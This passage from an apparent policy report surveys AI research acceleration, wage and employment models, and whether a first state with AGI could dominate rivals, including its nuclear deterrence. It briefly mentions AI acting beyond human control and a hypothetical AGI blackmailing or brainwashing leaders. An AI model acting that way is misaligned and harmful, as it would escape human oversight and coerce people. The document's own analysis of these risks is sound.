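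The figure comes partly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they were.

Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's assessors found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. METR also reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI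 in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

Anthropic's account moved in the same direction during 2026. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. Cotra reports that by November the company was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

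Doubling the pace of AI progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Progress comes from more chips as well as better software, so software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Because experiments also limit research, Cotra calculates that labour would have to become four to nine times as productive to speed up software that much. Researchers would then use up the easy ideas sooner and need still more help to maintain the pace, which brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold.

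Staff at Anthropic informally report a twelvefold gain, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure, but this is weak support. When Anthropic cited a staff survey in an earlier report, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Cotra's figure also depends on how easily labour can substitute for experiments, which nobody has measured well.

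In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the report persuaded him that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but moved him only moderately towards expecting an explosion in AI progress afterwards. Labour has already sped up progress without more chips, which counts against the strictest bottleneck theories, but a shortage of computing power could still slow it later. Even without an explosion, he expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and doubts that society could handle that pace.

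OpenAI describes a larger role for people. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and OpenAI does not expect research as a whole to speed up as much as coding has.

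Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts, including some of Todd's own, and most were too low. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by December, but the two companies passed that in July. Cotra predicted in January that METR's time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March considered this much too conservative.

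These errors are a reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress, but they are weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, which would require the loop to strengthen as it runs. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil defended slower timelines, with a median of 2040 for full automation, but still gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A government that took even this sceptical forecast seriously would have reason to prepare within a couple of years.

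### Why use may lag behind ability

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the world would change as fast as AI improves. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes invention, application and diffusion. Invention produces general methods, such as language models, and can be quick. Application, which turns a method into a product, takes longer because developers often learn only from real use how the work of a hospital or a law firm differs from a benchmark. Diffusion, the spread of products into use, is slower still. Organisations must redesign jobs, retrain staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators, and a better model shortens few of these steps. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades in fields where errors can kill, such as medicine.

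If they are right, societies have some unplanned protection, because many of the institutions that slow the adoption of AI must also adapt to it. A hospital that takes ten years to hand diagnosis over to AI also gives its radiologists ten years to find other work. In the earlier model of displacement, slow adoption holds down the share of workers displaced each year, even if AI itself improves tenfold.

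Recent evidence about what AI can do partly fits this view. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

Sales still suggest that uptake is fast. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when he wrote in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year is only about 0.1% of world output, but three more years of eightfold annual growth would take it to $51 trillion, more than a third of what the world now produces. Unless growth slows sharply, AI will spread much faster than electricity did.

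Revenue is an imperfect guide to AI's diffusion because a firm can pay for AI long before changing how it works. This may be why the effects on output and employment remain hard to see. Even an AGI that could handle its own deployment would need managers to accept the changes and regulators to approve them.

Slow diffusion protects societies least where people can use AI without waiting for institutions to adopt it. AI companies can use their own models as soon as the models work, and Udinmwen reports that some researchers already spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Recursive self-improvement could therefore happen much faster than change in the rest of the economy. Attackers do not have to wait either, because they can use a model to break into a hospital's network and harm the hospital even if it has not adopted AI.

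Slow diffusion could even make the eventual shock larger. Ord warns that big jumps between models would deny society the chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable ones cause. If several generations of AI appear while a hospital is still approving the first, the hospital may go straight from software that drafts letters to software that outperforms its doctors.

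## Jobs, wages and growth

AI's effect on pay depends on which parts of a job it takes over. Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A doctor, for example, examines patients, explains treatments and writes notes. If software writes the notes, the doctor can see more patients, so an hour of the doctor's time becomes more valuable. If software can later do the rest as well, no clinic will pay a doctor more than the software costs to run. Automation could therefore raise wages for years before lowering them.

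### Why wages may rise and then fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, apply this idea to a whole economy. They rank tasks by complexity, meaning how much computing power a machine would need to perform them. Machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that limit rises as technology improves. People can do all the tasks. The tasks are complements, so more of one is of limited use without more of the others, just as a restaurant gains little from extra cooks if nobody serves the food.

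Automating a task has two opposite effects on wages. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers what each worker adds. The first effect is stronger when few tasks are automated, and the second when many are. Suppose an economy has equal amounts of labour and capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and wages start at 1. With the degree of complementarity between tasks that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages rise to about 1.46 when machines can do 30 per cent of tasks. When machines can do half, wages are back at 1, although output has doubled.

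More capital delays the fall in wages but can make it steeper. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that are harder to substitute for one another, wages keep rising until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks. By the time machines can do 91 per cent, wages have fallen by about 85 per cent. A long period of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that wages won't fall later.

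Wages also depend on how fast firms invest. When firms build more machines, labour becomes scarcer relative to capital and wages rise. Korinek and Suh describe a race between this investment and automation, and simulate four versions of it. In each, machines initially perform 61 per cent of tasks and workers receive 66 per cent of income.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
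| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | Output grows about 2% a year and wages rise with it |
| Baseline AGI | Every task after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation; growth reaches 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, with a long tail left to people | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

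With these starting values, a collapse cuts wages to a little over a third of their initial level. Korinek and Suh assume that AGI can do physical as well as cognitive work. If it could do only cognitive work, the outcome would be closer to the bout of automation, at least until robots could do physical work too. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) says that wages may decline if automation is too quick, "even if full automation is never reached". Wages might recover eventually, but only after workers had spent most of a decade on much lower pay.

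### Whether workers as a group would lose

Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, is more hopeful about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can eventually do all useful work and that computing power grows without limit. In his model, an economy cannot keep growing without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, but it can grow with a fixed amount of "supplementary" work, such as live performance. Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people.

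Workers are then worth at most the computing power they save. Suppose it costs $30 an hour to rent the chips that can do an accountant's work. Firms will pay an accountant up to $30 an hour, because hiring one frees the chips for other work, but they won't pay more. Wages stop growing with the economy, and the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 10²⁸ for eight billion people. If the world's computers reached 10³⁰, people would supply less than 1 per cent of the total computing power.

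Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Suppose some workers moved to a town without AGI and produced what they used to produce. If they had been adding less than this in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive market already arranges work to maximise output, so they must have been adding, and earning, at least as much as before.

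The two papers conflict less than they appear to. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, machines first raise wages, but after full automation wages collapse to the level of an economy where machines do nothing. Restrepo compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing power, so his proof does not rule out a fall from 2026 wages, which already include what workers gain from their tools.

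The imaginary town would also need land and energy, and AGI firms might outbid it. Restrepo concedes that the proof then no longer shows that wages rise. Wages and income from land together would still rise, but that would not help a tenant who owns no land. Korinek and Suh find that if production needs a resource in fixed supply, wages eventually fall even under business as usual.

How the economy gets to AGI may matter more for stability than what AGI eventually does to it. Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually if chips are scarce, with total wages rising throughout. If chips are plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing, he expects firms to adopt each new algorithm at once, causing some workers to lose income suddenly. The large sums that some AI researchers already spend on coding agents suggest that computing costs still slow the automation of the most demanding work,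 though they would slow it less if chips became cheaper.

### Acemoglu's calculation

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, the Nobel prizewinning economist Daron Acemoglu (2025) started from what language models could do that year. He used Hulten's theorem, under which making a task cheaper raises productivity across the economy by roughly the percentage saving multiplied by the task's share of total costs.

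Acemoglu took AI to be relevant to about 20 per cent of tasks and expected firms to find it profitable for 23 per cent of those within ten years, which makes 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested a 27 per cent saving in labour costs, and labour accounted for about 57 per cent of the cost of the tasks:

0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

Acemoglu estimated that AI would make productivity about 0.7 per cent higher after ten years. He lowered this to roughly 0.5 per cent because the experiments behind the estimate had tested AI on easy tasks, where success is simple to define.

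The result depends heavily on the inputs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's own research body, the Anthropic Institute, describes three scenarios for 2030. Using each scenario's assumptions in the same multiplication gives results that differ by up to a factor of twenty.

| Case | Share of workers' tasks done with AI | Gain per task | Labour's share of costs | Rise in productivity |
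|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 4.6% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.7% |
| Modest change by 2030 | 4% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.7% |
| Substantial change by 2030 | 12% | 0.45 | 0.60 | 3.2% |
| Extreme change by 2030 | 30% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 14.4% |

The gains per task in the three scenarios are logarithms, so 0.30 means 35 per cent more output for the same work and 0.80 means a little more than double the output. Korinek and colleagues' full model gives productivity figures of 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 per cent, which are almost the same.

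Later evidence suggests that Acemoglu's estimate of how much work AI can profitably do was too low. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 AI was relevant to 14 per cent of workers' tasks and did about a tenth of the work within them. That is 1.4 per cent of all labour, or nearly a third of what Acemoglu expected after ten years. Their estimate is rough, because the 14 per cent comes from how people use Claude and the tenth is a judgement based on business surveys. Acemoglu's estimate of the saving per task, 27 per cent, has held up better and is only slightly below the 30 to 45 per cent that Korinek and colleagues assume for 2026.

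*Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the calculation leaves out the most important channel, AI's effect on research. Korinek and colleagues include this effect and find that it adds little by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of productive ideas by only 0.6 per cent, because research still needs physical work. They say this is probably a lower bound because their model omits some ways research and automation could speed each other up.

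Despite his low estimate, Acemoglu was one of more than 200 economists, executives and researchers who signed an open letter in July urging policymakers to study AI's economic effects and build guardrails before a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" (Fortune, 2026).

### Why some tasks could hold back the rest

Acemoglu's multiplication works only for small changes. Once a task becomes very cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, so further price cuts have less effect. Most spending then goes to tasks that are hard to automate.

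This effect is easy to calculate for cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues define cognitive occupations as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62 per cent of American workers. Labour receives about 60 per cent of income, so cognitive work makes up roughly 37 per cent of costs. If AGI did all of it at a tenth of the present cost, output would rise by about 80 per cent, assuming the same total amount of labour and capital and the complementarity that Korinek and colleagues assume. If AGI did the work for nothing, output would reach about two and a half times its present level. Further improvements in AI's cognitive ability could not raise it beyond that, because people would still have to do physical work such as pouring concrete and laying cables.

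More capital, better robots or new inventions could raise that ceiling. Even if the ceiling held, the transition might not be calm. An economy that reached it in ten years would grow by nearly 10 per cent a year, and most of its office workers would have to find other work.

### What the 2026 figures can show

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). AI contributed to this growth, largely because companies were building it. In the first estimate, which put growth at 3.4 per cent, business investment grew at a 12.7 per cent rate, the fastest since 2020 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 per cent. Consumer spending was also strong, and imports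 of chips offset some of the boost from investment.

Building a data centre adds to GDP even if it never makes its users more productive. It can also take resources from other projects. Home building fell at a 3.3 per cent rate, which Rainey attributes to data centres crowding it out. This is a mild case of the competition for scarce resources that could undermine Restrepo's proof.

Output per hour is a better test of whether AI is making workers more productive, but any gain so far would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. If AI does 1.4 per cent of all labour, Acemoglu's formula implies a total gain of about 0.3 per cent.

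A fall in the labour share would be just as hard to attribute to AI. Models of automation predict such a fall, but the US labour share was falling long before language models. Korinek and colleagues estimate that it fell by slightly more than four percentage points over the four decades after 1980. Large profits for chipmakers during a building boom could also lower the share, even if AI replaced no workers.

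### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records are more detailed than national totals. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at American firms that used ADP for payroll throughout that period. It divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

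They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three fifths, up from a gap of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

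Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright, and employment was flat or rising where people mainly use AI as an assistant. This pattern fits the task model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace the formal knowledge graduates bring than the practical knowledge that comes with experience.

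Other causes could produce at least part of the gap. Higher interest rates discourage hiring, but in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) the same three economists argue that rates do not explain why entry-level hiring in exposed occupations fell so much more. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. It remains when they exclude technology firms, which might have overhired during the pandemic.

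Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education each occupation requires. Graduates may face a weak job market for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may affect them because it is good at what universities teach. Some trends also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which contains few small firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

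The evidence is worth taking seriously, but it shows a limited problem. Fortune (2026) reports from the same research group's data that employment across all ages in the most exposed occupations fell by only 0.2 per cent in the year to April 2026. Past forecasts are another reason for caution. Anthropic notes that a well-known study judged about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to offshoring, but that employment in most of those jobs had grown healthily a decade later.

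### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

The same three scenarios from Korinek and colleagues also cover how AI might affect employment and pay by 2030. In them, AI takes over part of the work in cognitive occupations, and some displaced workers have to look for jobs elsewhere. This takes time, because a software engineer cannot easily become an electrician. The paper does not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

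| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
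| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even the extreme scenario falls short of AGI, since AI does only about half of today's cognitive work and robots do not improve rapidly. Electricians and builders do very well in this scenario because their labour becomes scarce. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected of AI. When they ran the typical answers through the model, the results were close to the substantial scenario.

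How quickly employers can cut pay determines whether AI mainly lowers cognitive workers' wages or puts them out of work. In the extreme scenario, if wages for cognitive work adjusted immediately, they would end up 42 per cent below the level without AI, but hardly anyone would be out of work as a result. If wages barely adjusted, 24 per cent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. The average wage across all workers in this scenario is 10 per cent higher than without AI, but 9 per cent lower if the economy is slow to add capital.

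### When a painful transition becomes an unstable one

A transition can hurt millions of people without destabilising a country. Annual unemployment in the United States reached nearly 10 per cent after the global financial crisis, but its elections and courts kept working. Unemployment in the extreme scenario is not much higher, at 11.9 per cent. After the crisis, unemployment fell once the economy recovered, whereas AI could keep displacing people. In the earlier displacement model, the number of people without a place keeps growing if displacement speeds up and adaptation does not.

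In the extreme scenario, the government would have plenty to tax. The economy is a third larger, but workers' share of it falls to three-quarters of its former level, so their total income is about the same as without AI and owners of capital receive the whole gain. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would compensate cognitive workers for their losses. That is roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, or about a sixth of all capital income. A state that relies on taxing pay would need new revenue, a point Anthropic concedes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If it tried to tax capital, owners might move their assets abroad or use their wealth to block the tax.

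Mediocre automation could strain public finances more than a powerful AI that makes the country much richer. Korinek and colleagues also consider a case in which AI has the reach and productivity of the substantial scenario, nearly always replaces workers and creates no new tasks for them. The economy in this case is slow to add capital. GDP is 7.2 per cent higher than without AI, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 per cent of GDP. Compensating cognitive workers would take 84 per cent of the gain.

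Falling demand could make either case worse. People who lose their jobs spend less, so firms sell less and dismiss more workers. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this spiral, as well as financial crises and politics. Central banks normally respond to a slump by cutting interest rates, and governments by spending more. Both measures raise demand, which encourages firms to hire, but they would reduce unemployment less if firms could meet that demand with AI.

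Voters may not wait for compensation. Korinek and colleagues note that American workers displaced by Chinese imports never received most of the compensation that economists considered affordable. Cognitive workers far outnumber those factory workers and live in every region. They might win help sooner, unless AI had already weakened their bargaining power, but they might also support the kind of destructive reaction that Polanyi described.

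The three scenarios barely differ before the end of 2027, so governments may not be able to tell from economic data which one is happening until then. In the extreme scenario, a government would then have about two years to design a transfer as large as Social Security and Medicare, pass it into law and start paying people.

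## Whether the first state with AGI could dominate the others

A state that reached AGI well before its rivals might gain more than a richer economy. It might gain a decisive strategic advantage over all of them. Adherents of the dominance doctrine reach this conclusion in three steps:

1. Once AI does most AI research, a small lead in AI grows into a large one.
2. The large lead brings new weapons, new defences or far greater industrial capacity.
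3. These overcome every rival, including those with nuclear weapons.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues for all three steps in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, which could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He argues that a lead of one to three years could then be decisive, or even a few months if AI improved fast enough.

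Mitre and Joel Predd, also of RAND, are more cautious. They list five hard problems that AGI could pose for national security. It might suddenly yield a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not hit back in kind. It might shift the balance of power more broadly as armed forces adopt it. It might also help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, act as an independent agent beyond human control, or provoke a dangerous race before it exists. Only the wonder weapon and the shift in power could directly give one state dominance over the rest.

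### When a small lead grows

Suppose two countries do the same AI research with the same number of chips, but one starts six months earlier. In the earlier model of recursive self-improvement, progress speeds up if *r*, the return to research, is greater than 1. If *r* is 1.2, the leader's software is about 1.5 times as efficient as the follower's when the follower starts. Just under six years later, it is 4 times as efficient, although the follower is still six months behind. If *r* is 0.8, the leader's advantage shrinks over twenty years from about 1.3 times to less than 1.1 times.

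Davidson and colleagues estimate that a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes a thousandfold gain. Even a fourfold advantage is therefore modest, at about a fifth of a leap on a logarithmic scale. A lead of a few months would be decisive only if progress were closer to their fastest scenario, in which efficiency grows a millionfold or more within months. A six-month lead could then be worth two leaps.

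The calculation also assumes that neither country affects the other's progress. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests that a state with a large enough lead could interfere with its adversaries' AI development, which might make a temporary lead permanent. But states that are behind can also copy the leader.

### How far ahead the leaders are

So far, followers have stayed fairly close to the leaders. Pruet and colleagues observed in February 2026 that only a few countries produce frontier models but that many groups are not far behind. As of late 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. At the rate METR measured, the length of task a model can complete roughly triples in six months. The true gap is probably wider, because the leading American companies have stronger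 unreleased models. Still, there is little sign of the uncatchable lead that Anthropic once described to investors.

Followers keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. How much distillation helps is uncertain. According to Reuters, one American official said the US government considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

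Distillation works only if the follower can get answers from the leader's model. A company could prevent it by using its best model only for its own research, though spies might still steal the model or the methods behind it. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could convey the essential recipe for a leading model in an hour-long call. In the RAND collection edited by Mitre and others, Karl Mueller writes that China might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting Americans reach AGI first and then putting it to better use.

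Chips are harder to copy. In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. That would favour China, which had built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. But Epoch AI's estimate from November 2026 suggests that chips limit China more than electricity does. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

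A comparison of two sites suggests that an American lead in computing could outlast a lead in models, though it does not give the ratio between two countries' total computing power. If two states had equally good AI, the one with ten times the chips could run ten times as many AI researchers. Pruet and colleagues consider whether this would bring scientific discoveries decisively faster to be one of the main uncertainties. They also point out that spare computing power is of little use in an emergency if a government cannot redirect it quickly. A state with fewer chips but firmer control over them might do better in a crisis than its total suggests.

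### Turning better AI into stronger armed forces

Aschenbrenner's main example of a technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition led by the United States destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, sensors, stealth and similar technology. If AI produced ten years of progress every year, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's.

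However, the coalition's forces already owned their weapons and had trained with them, whereas a state with AGI would have to build what its AI designed. In the same RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AI with brilliant ideas for drone swarms. Someone must still set up factories and production lines, and the armed forces must then learn to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people with different goals and knowledge. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

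Mitre draws a similar lesson from the history of military innovation, in which adopting a technology well has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. If AGI follows this pattern, the state that gets it first may not gain the most.

Aschenbrenner answers that robots could multiply factories. This is possible, but it would take much longer than the few months in which he thinks a lead could become decisive. Cyberattacks are more likely to give a sudden advantage because they need no factories. Fearon accepts that a state able to remove every intruder from its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while. But he also expects widespread hacking to make commanders less confident that any complex operation will work, which might discourage them from attacking.

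A small improvement in AI planning could also bring a sudden, large advantage on the battlefield. Pruet and colleagues describe moves that look attractive but turn out badly several decisions later, as can happen when an army rearranges its supply lines. Once one side's AI could look far enough ahead, it could set traps that the other side's planners could not see.

### Why nuclear arsenals are hard to disarm

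Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, so it could not deter an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. A nuclear-armed state has a secure second strike if enough of its weapons would survive any attack to do unacceptable damage in return. According to an article in Lawfare, the most important geostrategic question is whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence, ahead of who builds AGI first.

Fearon argues that the first state with AGI would not dominate the others. Following Schelling, he says nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the US population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In a conventional war between great powers, the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an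 auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more.

To escape this, a state would need to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or block nearly all of them in flight. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do both. In his account, better sensors would find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage land-based weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

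A first strike has to work almost perfectly. Suppose an attacker must destroy 200 weapons and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, it destroys all 200 only about 13 per cent of the time. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9 per cent still leaves a risk of about 18 per cent that at least one survives. The chances are probably not independent, though, because one hidden flaw in the attacker's software could spoil the whole operation. A government cannot find such flaws by rehearsing the attack on another country's real arsenal, so Fearon doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate the odds.

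Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made the same point about testing in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In a summary of the interview, Luisa Rodriguez adds that even a 95 per cent effective first strike would not change the stakes. That could mean destroying 95 per cent of 200 weapons, which leaves ten, or having a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, which leaves the attacker with a one-in-twenty risk of losing cities.

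Rodriguez considers a cyberattack on a country's nuclear command perhaps the most plausible route, because even a bunker 700 metres underground depends on networks to send out orders. Fearon suggests physically disconnecting those networks from outside systems (air-gapping). Orders to submarines and mobile launchers may still have to travel by radio, so he also suggests encrypting them and giving sender and receiver printed tables of random codes. Cutting communications would probably do only temporary damage, so an attacker would also have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government.

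Acting at random also helps the defender. If a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in private, an AI cannot predict the choice, however intelligent it is, because it has no information about how the coin landed. Similarly, missiles that change course at random are harder to intercept.

A state could also get around missile defence by delivering nuclear weapons in other ways. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and Fearon thinks a desperate state could bring in small nuclear devices the same way. American missile defences already appear to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. If AI made submarines easy to detect at sea, Russia could move missile submarines into Lake Baikal, where anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

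Aschenbrenner's own example shows how demanding missile defence is. He notes that Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of the roughly 300 missiles Iran launched in 2024. If all of them had been nuclear, about three would have got through.

Fearon has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and officers. He regards mass mind control as fanciful and says nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in such a world. Blackmail is more plausible, but an attacker would need to control enough people to stop every surviving submarine and launcher from firing.

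### What more computing power cannot solve

Some of these obstacles may be beyond any computer. In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which Fearon cites, Edward Geist and Alvin Moon of RAND examine limits set by the laws of physics and by computational complexity, which is how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) explains that even exponential growth in computing power may not help, because the work needed for some problems grows faster than that and other problems have no general method of solution.

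Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, applies this to sensor fusion, the task of combining readings from many sensors into one picture. Suppose three sensors each detect 20 objects, and an attacker has to work out which readings come from the same object. There are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match them. Adding one decoy multiplies that number by 441. If computers doubled in speed every year, an attacker using brute force would need almost nine years to make up for the decoy.

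A sensible attacker would look for shortcuts rather than use brute force. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* acknowledges that many complexity results describe the worst case, while AI often finds good answers by shortcuts. A better sensor might also tell a decoy from a submarine directly, leaving much less to calculate. Fearon reports that Geist thinks theoretical computer science makes it certain that AGI could not solve the sensor problems of a disarming strike. That claim seems too strong. But the defender chooses the decoys, so it can push the attacker's problem towards the worst case, and identifying most of the weapons correctly would not be enough for a disarming strike.

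### Power short of conquest

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Fearon's argument applies to the others only if a nuclear-armed ally would run a serious risk to defend them. He accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory from an opponent without nuclear weapons, or from a nuclear-armed opponent that does not consider the territory vital, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. Better targeting could also help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that defenders would gain more than attackers overall, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross ground.

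An economic lead might be enough to coerce other states. Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that superintelligence could raise growth to tens of per cent a year. If one of two equal economies grew by 30 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent, the first would be about ten times as large after a decade. Fearon replies that the United States already has a far greater advantage over North Korea and has not been able to make it give up its weapons. But North Korea's defiance has left it poor and isolated, and many governments would concede a good deal on trade or technology to avoid that. Such a lead would therefore give a state great influence, though not a decisive strategic advantage.

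An attacker could also combine a first strike with missile defences. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale notes that a state with good defences could tolerate an imperfect first strike. If ten weapons survived and the defences stopped each one with 90 per cent probability, there would be about a 35 per cent chance that none got through. Few leaders would accept those odds, but they are far better than the odds against all 200 weapons.

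AI could also make better missile defences affordable. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published by AI Frontiers and the Foundation for American Innovation, estimates that each dollar spent on missiles now forces the other side to spend ten on defence. If AI did most of the design and production work, an interceptor might cost $100,000 while a rival without such AI still paid $1 million for a missile. The ratio would then favour the defender by ten to one, although interceptors would not stop a smuggled bomb.

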